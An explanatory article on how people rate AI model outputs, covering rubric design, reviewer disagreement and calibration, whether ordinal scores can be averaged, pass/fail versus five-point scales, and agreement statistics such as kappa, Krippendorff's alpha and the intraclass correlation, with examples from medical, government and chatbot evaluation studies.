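# Human ratings of AI model outputs: reviewer disagreement, calibration and what one reviewer's score can represent

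## What is a reviewer's rating, and how do organisations collect it?

A reviewer's rating is the score one person gives to one output of an AI system on one criterion, usually on a short scale such as 1 to 5. Organisations collect these ratings because much of what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write can't be checked against an answer key. A program can easily check whether a model got a sum right, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a summary of a patient's notes left out something the next doctor needs, or whether a reply to a frightened person was a good one. Organisations use the scores to compare models, to decide whether a product is ready for the public, and sometimes to train the next model.

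People who score responses are called raters, annotators, labellers or graders, among other names; "reviewer" covers them all. A reviewer works from a rubric, the written instructions that define each criterion or each point on the scale. A 1 to 5 scale is ordinal, meaning its points are ordered but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. A short ordinal scale with words attached to some or all of its points is called a Likert-style scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Organisations collect scores to learn about the quality of the response itself, which nobody can observe directly. Specialists in psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement, call this latent quality.

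### From one response to an average

A parent asks a government services chatbot how to apply for free childcare, and it replies in four sentences with a link. A reviewer reads the question and the reply, checks the official guidance and the rubric for accuracy, and enters a 4 out of 5. The score goes into a table row that also identifies the response, the reviewer and the criterion. After several hundred ratings, an analyst takes the mean of the scores, and a dashboard shows 4.3. That figure depends partly on decisions somebody made before the reviewer opened the first reply, although it looks like a property of the chatbot alone.

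An organisation first has to choose which replies to have rated. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how the model does on ordinary traffic, while a set of deliberately difficult questions reveals faults faster but gives an average that describes only difficult questions. The organisation also has to decide what counts as one item. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team was marking trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and could not settle whether an interrupted exchange was one item or three. The team chose the larger unit because it expected this to raise agreement, but it then could not count how often a remark came up, although repetition may well sway a jury. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a reply can look fine alone but useless as the third answer in a conversation that is making no progress.

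Organisations also choose the form of the judgement. A reviewer can score one reply at a time, choose the better of two replies shown side by side, or give a yes/no verdict. According to the review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comparison helps when people struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently, while single scores give graded distinctions but depend on how each person reads the scale. Comparison doesn't show how good either reply is, so a model can win 70% of its contests against a rival when both are poor. A yes/no verdict can improve agreement where the criterion is clear-cut, but it loses nuance.

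A team can also ask reviewers for one overall score or for separate scores on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and tone. Separate scores show where a reply fell short, but they take longer, and someone has to decide whether and how to combine them.

The choice of reviewer probably matters most. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, all of whom had struggled with it. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on an online platform, are cheap and plentiful. Contractors cost more, but organisations can train them over weeks. Domain experts such as doctors or lawyers can spot errors that both groups would miss, and end users are best placed to judge whether a reply helped them. Some organisations assign all the rating to one named expert whose judgement they trust.

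Expert review is slow. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a team based mainly at the University of Wisconsin built an instrument for rating AI summaries of medical notes on nine criteria, mostly with five-point scales. Seven physicians used it. Three senior colleagues first scored three example cases and used them to teach a live training session. After days of practice, each reviewer scored three more cases alone before the study's evaluations began. To get scores across the whole scale, the team told some of the models to make mistakes. A typical evaluation took a junior physician about 11 minutes and a senior one about 10. At that pace, the study's 779 evaluations would take roughly 140 hours of doctors' time.

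Three further arrangements can protect the score. Blinding means that reviewers do not know which system wrote the text, or whether a person did. Overlap means that two or more reviewers score some of the same responses. Without it, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a poor response or a harsh reviewer. Adjudication combines several scores for one response into one, by taking the mean, median or majority vote, or through a discussion that ends in an agreed score. The result is a panel score.

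When organisations average ratings, they also choose whether to weight each rating or each reply equally. Suppose ten replies went to three reviewers each and ninety replies went to one reviewer each. A plain mean over the 120 ratings gives the first ten replies a quarter of the weight, though they are a tenth of the replies.

### A rubric from 2020

OpenAI published one of the best documented rubrics of the early period in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used side-by-side comparisons for the training data, but to find out how one model's summaries were better than another's, they had reviewers score single summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The accuracy scale is paraphrased below.

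| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing false, and nothing likely to mislead |
| 6 | No wording in the rubric; a separate list of questions and answers dealt with it |
| 5 | The ceiling for any summary with a claim, however minor, that the post lacks or contradicts |
| 4 | At least one claim of real substance that the post lacks or contradicts |
| 2 and 3 | No wording |
| 1 | Wholly wrong or invented, or the direct opposite of the post |

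A summary with a substantial addition gets a 4 and one with a small addition gets a 5, and each reviewer has to decide which additions are substantial. The reviewer also has to decide when a summary with no unsupported claims still falls short of perfect and gets a 6, presumably because something in it could mislead. "Accuracy" has a narrow meaning on this scale. The reviewer checks the summary only against the post, so a summary that faithfully repeats a falsehood from the post earns a 7.

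The process was careful for its time. The researchers hired reviewers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, paid them to train on a common set of summaries, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They ran a shared chat room for hard cases and dismissed the weakest performers. In most batches they repeated one standard kind of comparison to detect changes in the reviewers' tastes over the months. When collecting comparisons, though, they sent most items to a single reviewer to increase throughput, and took 10 to 20% of each reviewer's questions from a shared pool.

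Limited overlap between reviewers also affected the scores. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed seven-point ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. The data contained 6,312 ratings from 15 reviewers, and many summaries were scored by only one of them. Some reviewers were consistently harsher than others, and one kept largely to the middle of the scale. A model called T5 ranked first among the models on raw averages, but two of the models trained on human feedback overtook it after a statistical correction for these reviewer differences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the analysis as a proof of concept, and the short four-criterion scale limits it, but the raw averages had evidently depended in part on which reviewers scored which model.

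### Three current programmes

The UK's Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions only from guidance on the government's website. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria: whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance, whether it addresses the question, whether its facts are right, whether it is complete, whether the system performs consistently, and whether the answer could embarrass the government. The team applies these criteria using three kinds of evidence. Automated tests include a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Content designers and subject specialists read and score answers by hand. Live monitoring flags suspect conversations for a person to look at. In the web pilot, the team scored 419 whole conversations and 1,084 individual question-answer pairs by hand.

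Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that answer accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that applies to published government content, and many of the answers marked inaccurate were correct but covered only part of the question. The team deserves credit for stating this strict standard, which makes the 90% a pass rate for completeness as well as correctness. The post doesn't separate the experts' verdicts from those of the automated tools. The official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, published by DSIT (the science and technology department), describes manual evaluation as a source of performance estimates for internal communication and "stakeholder alignment".

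*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week's discharges in April 2025 at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. A physician wrote one summary in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model, working inside the hospital's record system, wrote the other. Eight clinicians reviewed the summaries, two to each pair, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers added the three scores into a total between 3 and 15. The reviewers had written instructions but, unlike the Wisconsin physicians, did not practise together.

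The median total score was 14 for both the physicians' summaries and the model's. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences offset each other in the total. Mehri and colleagues also asked the reviewers whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both reviewers said yes to 279 of the physicians' summaries and 249 of the model's, while at least one reviewer did not say yes to 13 of the physicians' and 43 of the model's. These answers came from the same reviewers reading the same texts, and they give a hospital manager a reason to hesitate before concluding from the totals alone that the two were equally good.

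OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence on chatbots, and judged each response desirable or undesirable. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. The then-current version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o on mental health emergencies, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, so a fall of 39% could take a model from 50 undesired responses in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

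### Agreement, correctness and two kinds of calibration

Arguments about ratings rely mainly on four terms, which people often confuse. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses and would recur if the reviewers scored them again. Validity is how well the scores reflect the property they are supposed to measure. Accuracy is the share of responses that are correct when checked against an answer key, a test or a verified fact. Calibration has two meanings. Reviewer calibration brings reviewers to a common standard, by training or by statistical adjustment. Score calibration means finding out how often responses with a given score are correct.

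Reviewers can agree with each other and still misjudge accuracy, as this made-up example shows. In the UK, paper tax returns are due by 31 October and online returns by 31 January. Four chatbot answers tell a taxpayer when to file online. Two are long and neatly laid out but wrongly give the October date, and two are short and correct. Three reviewers score all four answers for accuracy without looking anything up, and each gives the long answers 5 and the short ones 3.

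The reviewers agree completely. If they repeated the task next week in the same way, they would give the same scores, so reliability is as high as it can be. The mean score is 4 out of 5, but only 50% of the four answers are correct. Both answers rated 3 are correct, and both rated 5 are wrong. Checking the scores against the tax authority's website would reveal this, and that check is score calibration. More reviewer calibration would change nothing, because the three reviewers already share a standard, and it is the wrong one. This pattern is plausible. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives a stable preference for longer responses as its example of judgements that are consistent and invalid.

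### How teams check quality in practice

Most teams nonetheless rely mainly on agreement. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, dating from 1972 to 2026, on the quality of annotation (the wider field of labelling and scoring data by hand). In late 2025 they also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They divide the process into four stages: designing the task, managing reviewers and collecting scores, assessing quality, and improving or adjudicating the result. They found that agreement between reviewers was the primary signal of quality, and seven of the ten interviewees calculated it. Eight looked through some of the scores to see whether they passed what they called the "sniff test", and four compared reviewers' answers with gold labels, which are answers settled beforehand, often by an expert. Harvey and colleagues chose the ten for variety, and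 all hold research roles in North America, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each practice is elsewhere.

Agreement is a popular measure because it needs no answer key, only two scores for the same item. Several interviewees said that high agreement does not imply correctness, but they pursued it anyway because they expected peer reviewers and other outsiders to ask for it. The sniff tests do involve looking at the responses, but they mostly stayed informal, and nobody wrote them up.

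Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because it can have quite different causes. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five, each with its own remedy. The examples below apply their scheme to the childcare answer.

| Source | What lies behind it | How it might look | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The reviewer did not follow the instructions | A tired reviewer skips the official guidance | Retrain, give feedback, or drop the reviewer |
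| Ambiguity | The instructions leave the score open | The rubric is silent on whether an omission counts against accuracy | Rewrite the rubric or the scale |
| Impossibility | The item itself lacks the information | The parent never gave the child's age, and eligibility depends on it | Supply more context, or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The score turns on personal values or assumptions | One reviewer finds the tone brisk, another finds it cold | Sharpen the instructions or the scale |
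| Identity | The wrong kind of reviewer gave the score | The team wanted parents' opinions, and a reviewer pasted the task into a chatbot | Screen reviewers |

The remedy for subjectivity looks the weakest of the five, because ratings remain a matter of taste even when clearer instructions specify whose taste to apply. For the other four, the practical advice is to find the source of the disagreement before acting. An "unable to judge" button, for instance, helps to distinguish a vague rubric from an unanswerable item. Teams often skip this diagnosis. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that managers tended to treat every low-agreement score as the reviewer's error. The managers rejected many reviewers' work and did not pay them, which left any faults in the instructions or items uncorrected.

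## What does a point on the scale mean, and can points be averaged?

Averaging ratings involves adding them, which makes sense only if the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. A scale with equal steps is called an interval scale. Celsius is the usual example, because warming from 10 to 15 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 25. Finishing places in a race are only ordinal, because the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by a minute.

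Ratings seem to rank outputs without placing them at equal intervals. For instance, reviewers probably didn't treat every step in OpenAI's 2020 accuracy rubric as equal, since some of its points had no written description.

### How the spacing can decide the winner

Suppose system A gets ten 3s, while system B gets five 2s and five 5s. B has the higher mean, 3.5 to A's 3.0, but an analyst could reverse that ranking by attaching different numbers to the same five points.

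| Point on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Recoded numbers | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The recoding keeps the points in order, which is all an ordinal scale requires, and A now wins. The second set of numbers may even be more sensible. If a 2 means an answer would mislead a parent about free childcare, and a 3 means it is correct but incomplete, the step from 2 to 3 matters far more than the steps above it.

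The mean equals the number assigned to the lowest point plus, for each higher point, the size of the step up to it multiplied by the share of ratings that reach it. All of A's ratings reach 3 but only half of B's do, while half of B's reach 4 and 5 and none of A's do. Recoding changes the sizes of the steps but not these shares. The result flips because A has the higher mean only when the step up to 3 is large enough relative to the steps above it.

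Analysts can check whether the spacing between points affects which system has the higher average by comparing the systems' shares of ratings at or above each point. If one system has the larger share at every point above the lowest, it has the higher average under any recoding that keeps the points in order. If each system leads at some points, as here, the result depends on the spacing.

Switching to the median doesn't help in this case. A's median is 3, but B's two middle scores are 2 and 5, and the median is then usually taken as their average. The ranking therefore still reverses, with B ahead 3.5 to 3 on the usual numbers and behind 3 to 4 on the recoded ones.

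*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal methods in human-computer interaction research, reports that researchers have debated for nearly a century whether to treat ordinal data as metric, that is, as numbers with equal steps. They largely agree that metric methods are wrong for a single question with ordered answers, but disagree about totals or averages over several questions. A reviewer's 1 to 5 score on one criterion answers a single question, so the common practice of averaging scores on that criterion goes against that agreement.

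### The threshold model

Ordinal regression methods use the order of the points without assuming how far apart they are. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, recommend one version, the cumulative model, for most Likert-style ratings. The model assumes that a reviewer's impression of quality falls somewhere on a continuous line. Thresholds divide the line into sections, and the reviewer reports the section the impression falls in. A five-point scale has four thresholds, written τ₁ to τ₄. An impression below τ₁ is rated 1, one between τ₁ and τ₂ is rated 2, and so on up to 5 for an impression above τ₄.

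If the impressions of a system's responses follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of each point is

$$P(\text{score}=k)=\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The lowest point has no threshold beneath it, so its second term is 0, and the highest has none above it, so its first term is 1. In Bürkner and Vuorre's worked example, the thresholds on either side of point 2 lie at −1 and 1, with μ at 0 and σ at 1. The probability of a 2 is then 0.84 − 0.16, or 0.68. If quality improves so that μ rises to 1, the probability of a 2 falls to 0.48 and the probability of anything higher goes from 0.16 to 0.50.

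In practice, the software finds the thresholds, and the differences in μ between systems, that would make the observed scores most likely. It therefore estimates the spacing of the points from the data. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) apply the same formula to ratings of computer-generated text, with extra terms for the habits of individual reviewers and the peculiarities of individual items.

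### How averages go wrong

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) is the best-known criticism of averaging. Liddell and Kruschke reviewed every article that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals, and found that all those analysing ordinal data used metric methods. They showed that these methods can find differences that do not exist, miss real ones, and put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal questions together did not fix these problems.

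Bürkner and Vuorre list three causes: the points may not be equally spaced, the scores may pile up at one end of the scale, and the latent quality may vary more in one group than in another. Metric methods can't correct for unequal variation and sometimes can't detect it.

When quality varies more in one system than in another, the better system can get the lower average rating, even if the thresholds are evenly spaced. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. System C's latent quality averages 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. System D's averages 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2. By the formula, C gets an average rating of 4.84 and D gets 4.44. The scale stops at 5, so D's best answers are rated no higher than C's good ones, while D's poor answers still lower its average.

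It isn't obvious, however, that an organisation should follow the threshold model here and rank D above C. C has the larger share of ratings at or above every point (84% against 69% for 5s, and almost 100% against 84% for 4s and 5s together), so it would have the higher average under any recoding that keeps the points in order. The model's ranking depends on how far D's best answers exceed the top threshold, which no reviewer recorded and the model infers from the assumed bell curve. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), which reviews the same dispute in the economics of well-being, points out that ordered-response models have a similar problem to averages when researchers use them to compare means. Even if D's answers were better on average, a hospital might prefer C because its quality is steadier.

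A more practical argument for ordinal methods is that they are more sensitive to real differences. Howcroft and Rieser estimated realistic thresholds and amounts of noise from existing ratings of generated text, then simulated comparisons between two systems, with 100 simulated experiments for each combination of settings. The ordinal model was always more likely than the metric one to detect a real difference, and with 50 items per system it did about as well as the metric model with 100. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gave the ordinal analysis some advantage. Still, halving the number of responses that reviewers have to read would save them a lot of work.

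### The defence of averaging

Many statisticians and working researchers think the worry is overdone. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, an article for medical educators, relies on a review by Geoff Norman, who specialises in research methods for medical education. Norman uses real and simulated data to argue that parametric tests such as the t test, which compares two means, give dependable answers with Likert-style data and are generally more robust than rank-based tests. The article also reports a more cautious view, which allows parametric tests if each group has at least five to ten observations and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Jones (2021) notes that metric regression often loses little when the scale has five or more points, but also cites the recent demonstrations of serious errors and favours ordinal models.

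The two sides are partly answering different questions. A t test on ratings tests whether the means of the recorded numbers differ by more than chance would produce, and a good deal of evidence supports Norman's view that it does this reliably. Liddell and Kruschke ask whether the latent quality differs, and in which direction. In the example of C and D, a t test with enough ratings would correctly show that C's mean rating is higher, but it would be wrong to conclude that C's average quality is higher. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) similarly distinguishes what a measurement means from what a statistical test assumes. It advises researchers to check whether a test's assumptions are plausible for their data, which is more useful than banning whole classes of test because a scale is ordinal.

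The mean is fairly harmless in several common situations. It is safest when one system leads at every point on the scale, because the spacing between points can't change the result. It also works well enough when two systems have similarly spread scores that mostly stay away from the ends of the scale, or when a team tracks one chatbot from month to month with the same rubric and reviewers and wants to notice a large drop. It is riskiest when scores bunch up at 4 and 5, as they often do for current models, or when a steady system is compared with an erratic one. An analyst can guard against the worst mistakes by publishing the share of ratings at each point beside the mean, and by checking whether two or three plausible recodings change the order of the systems.

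Asking reviewers more questions does not remove the problem. The total score in the Groningen study of discharge summaries gives a point lost for conciseness the same weight as a point lost for correctness, and few doctors would accept that the two matter equally.

### Points that reviewers skip

In the cases so far, the points have at least been in a sensible order. Statistical models can also show that reviewers or model judges do not use some points as steps at all.

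The evidence here comes from ratings of social media comments, not AI responses. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The questionnaire's ten items range from mild, such as whether a comment is respectful, to extreme, such as whether it calls for violence or genocide. Nine items have five ordered answers, and the tenth, on whether the comment is hate speech, has three. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same questionnaire to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, for 5,990 of the comments.

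They used a many-facet Rasch model, a type of threshold model that compares each point only with its neighbour. Here, a threshold is the level at which a rater is equally likely to choose either of two adjacent points. On a working scale the thresholds rise, so it takes a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". The thresholds are disordered if the estimated threshold between two points is lower than one further down the scale. This can't happen in the cumulative model described earlier, where the thresholds divide a single line and must be in order.

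Suppose a three-point scale has its first threshold at −1 and its second at 1. A response halfway between them gets the middle point 58% of the time. If the thresholds are disordered, with the first at 1 and the second at −1, the middle point never gets more than 16% of the ratings at any level of quality. It is therefore never the most likely rating, and as quality rises the most likely rating changes directly from the bottom point to the top.

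People had already had trouble with these scales. The version of the human ratings that Sachdeva and Boudol used keeps five points only for sentiment and respect. It reduces insult and attack/defend to four points, humiliation to three, and status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide and the overall hate speech question to two. Two options make some sense for an item like genocide, because a comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't, and it is hard to say what "neither agree nor disagree" would add.

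For the models, the thresholds were in order on four items (sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack/defend) and had a single step out of place on two (insult and status). On dehumanisation, violence and genocide they had no overall order. The models still agreed with one another quite well on violence and dehumanisation. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanisation, but only 0.547 for genocide. The alphas come from a smaller set of 70 comments and the thresholds from the 5,990, so the two results do not describe exactly the same ratings. They are nevertheless compatible, because raters who all jump from the bottom of a scale to the top at about the same place will agree closely, even if the points in between do not help to distinguish one comment from another.

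Teams that rate chatbot answers could run the same test, but few seem to. They could start by counting how often reviewers give each score. If reviewers hardly ever give a 2, the rubric probably describes a kind of answer that doesn't occur, or one that reviewers can't tell from a 1. Merging the two points then loses very little information.

### Five points or pass/fail?

Hamel Husain, an engineer who writes about testing AI products, argues in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) that teams might do better with two points than five. He says reviewers differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, and often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. A pass/fail verdict forces them to decide and is faster to make. Husain also argues that teams need larger samples to detect differences on a five-point scale. He answers the objection that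 pass/fail hides gradual progress by suggesting that teams split the question up. For example, a team can check separately whether each of five expected facts appears in an answer, and report that four of them did.

A pass rate is easier to understand than a mean rating, because a rate of 80% means that 80% of responses passed. But pass/fail scoring still has the spacing problem. In terms of the earlier calculation, a pass mark gives one step a size of 1 and every other step a size of 0, which is a rather extreme recoding. System A beats system B by 100% to 50% if the pass mark is 3, but loses by 0% to 50% if it is 4, so the rubric's author determines which system wins by choosing the mark. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy figure likewise depends on how strict its standard is.

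A pass mark also discards information. Two chatbots can both fail 20% of the time, one with answers slightly too thin and the other with harmful answers. The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of the general loss if quality follows a bell curve, reviewers apply the scale consistently, and the aim is to estimate a system's average quality. A five-point scale with thresholds one standard deviation apart, centred on the average, keeps about 91% of the information in an exact reading of latent quality. A pass mark that half the responses reach keeps 64%, so a team would need roughly 40% more ratings for the same precision. A pass mark that 90% of responses reach keeps only 34%. Husain's claim about sample sizes can therefore be right only if reviewers use the extra points so erratically that the noise outweighs the information gained.

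One small experiment points firmly the other way. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues describe a test at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, in which people judged eight texts from four language models by different methods. One group rated each text on a five-point scale, and another answered yes, no or "I don't know" to whether the text met each criterion. The researchers used the results to estimate how many participants a proper study would need.

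| | Five-point rating | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Participants needed to compare eight texts | 13 | 160 |
| Participants needed to compare four models | 32 | 382 |
| Average time per participant | 26 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Estimated cost of comparing the models | €169 | €2,492 |

On these figures, yes/no questions were slower and less sensitive, and two of the five people who answered them complained that they wanted an option between yes and no. Both methods still put the four models in the same overall order. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because five people per group is far too few for dependable estimates of this kind, and a twelvefold difference is much larger than the loss of information alone would normally explain.

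*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of medical answers, supports part of Husain's advice. Six physicians judged 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, GPT-4 a third and a Llama model a third. Three physicians judged each answer, both as a whole ("coarse") and one sentence at a time ("fine"). Both conditions used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree".

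The physicians agreed more on some criteria than on others. The figures below are Randolph's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The first two columns merge the five points into three. For the last column, the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one yes/no verdict on the whole answer, counting it as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect.

| Criterion | Whole answer, three points | Single sentences, three points | Yes/no verdict built from sentences |
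|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Judging answers sentence by sentence evidently helped physicians agree on correctness, but it made them agree much less on relevance, presumably because a sentence can look irrelevant without the rest of the answer. For correctness, doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 when physicians judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them by the sentence, while GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the models' longer answers impressed the physicians when they judged whole answers. Judging six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for the whole answer, but judging three gave similar results in about half the time.

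The move from five points to three also bears on the pass/fail dispute. Bologna and colleagues merged "agree" with "partially agree" because the distinction had added variability without adding value, as Husain would predict. But merging neighbouring points can only turn disagreements into exact matches, so a rise in raw agreement is no evidence that the finer distinction was worthless. The physicians also chose from five options, so the study can't show how they would have answered with two.

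Longer scales have been popular too, but the most direct recent comparison found that scale length made little difference to the reliability of human ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items, drawn from six standard test sets, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each student used all three scales in random order. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same items nearly the same numbers. For the average of the 12 students, it was 0.957 on the shortest scale, 0.941 on the middle one and 0.953 on the longest. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average varied more, at 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively.

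Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 is the best scale overall for getting model judges to agree with people. Its lead over 0 to 100 is small and did not hold for every kind of task: 0 to 10 did best on open-ended chatbot answers, and 0 to 100 on judging whether two sentences mean the same. The students' lower reliability on the 0 to 10 scale also came almost entirely from the six men (0.836, against 0.932 for the six women), so a few individuals may have caused it. More importantly, everyone could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 or 3.75 out of 5, so the experiment compared the ranges of the scales, not how many points they had. It also had no pass/fail condition.

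*A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) warns that ordinal models are often a poor fit for very long scales, because there are too many thresholds to estimate and the difference between a 71 and a 72 means very little. An analyst with 0 to 100 ratings therefore has little choice but to average them.

For most teams, the sensible choice probably depends on the criterion. Pass/fail fits a factual check with a clear standard, particularly when a reviewer can apply it to one claim at a time. A five-point scale with a description of each point suits qualities that come in degrees, such as completeness or clarity. Howcroft and Rieser consider it reasonable to begin with either type of scale. A team that starts with five or more points can measure how large the differences between systems are and simplify the scale later if they are large enough. It can also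 apply a pass mark to the ratings it already has. Starting with yes/no questions saves effort if the systems are far apart, but if they turn out to be close, the team will have collected data that cannot separate them.

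## How is disagreement between reviewers measured, and how large is it?

When two people score the same responses, the choice of statistic can make their agreement look weak or strong. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) studied how the political slant of language models changes with the language of the question. To check the study's method, two people rated the same 95 English passages on a five-point scale, from clearly against a political position to clearly for it. Their ratings matched on 62% of the passages and were within one point of each other on 89.5%. Statistics that correct for chance gave an agreement of 0.44 or 0.60 out of a maximum of 1, and a rank correlation gave 0.64.

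### The main statistics

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which two reviewers give the same score. Within-one agreement also counts scores that are one point apart. Both are easy to understand, but chance can inflate them. Two reviewers picking scores at random on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time and be within one point 52% of the time. On a three-point scale, they would be within one point 78% of the time.

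Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, gives the standard formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed share of exact matches. P_e is the share expected if each reviewer kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that.

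Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as seriously as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the gap between the two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

Here o_ij is the share of responses that one reviewer scored i and the other scored j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. Squaring the gaps between scores treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced.

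Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers and tolerates missing scores. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The ordinal version of alpha measures the distance between two points, c and k, by counting the ratings that lie between them:

$$\delta^2_{ck}=\left(\sum_{g=c}^{k}n_g-\frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

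where n_g is the number of ratings at point g. Stepping over a point that hardly anyone uses therefore adds little to the distance. Alpha also works out chance from everyone's ratings pooled together, while Cohen's kappa keeps each reviewer's mix of scores separate.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variance of the scores into a part that comes from the responses, a part that comes from some reviewers scoring higher than others, and a remainder. It has several versions, and two matter most here:

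$$\text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}+\sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}\qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Papers usually label the absolute-agreement version for a single reviewer ICC(2,1), and the consistency version ICC(3,1).

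### Does a harsh reviewer count as a disagreeing one?

Severity is a reviewer's tendency to score lower than other reviewers on the same responses, as some did in the OpenAI ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed. Some statistics count it as disagreement and others ignore it. Suppose a lenient reviewer gives equal numbers of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s to a large batch of responses, and a harsh reviewer scores every response exactly one point lower. The two never give the same score, but they put the responses in the same order.

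| Statistic | What it counts as disagreement | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Any difference in score | 0% |
| Within-one agreement | A difference of two points or more | 100% |
| Unweighted kappa | Any difference, after allowing for chance | −0.23 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The squared difference, after allowing for chance | 0.71 |
| Ordinal alpha | The squared distance in ratings, after allowing for chance | 0.69 |
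| ICC, absolute agreement | Differences in severity and all other inconsistency | 0.71 |
| ICC, consistency | Only inconsistency that remains after removing severity | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | Departures from a straight-line relationship | 1.00 |

The one-point gap in severity lowers weighted kappa, alpha and the absolute ICC by about 0.3 each, but does not affect the consistency ICC or the correlation. The size of the drop depends on the range of the scores. If the lenient reviewer had given only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers, the same gap would have reduced weighted kappa to 0.33.

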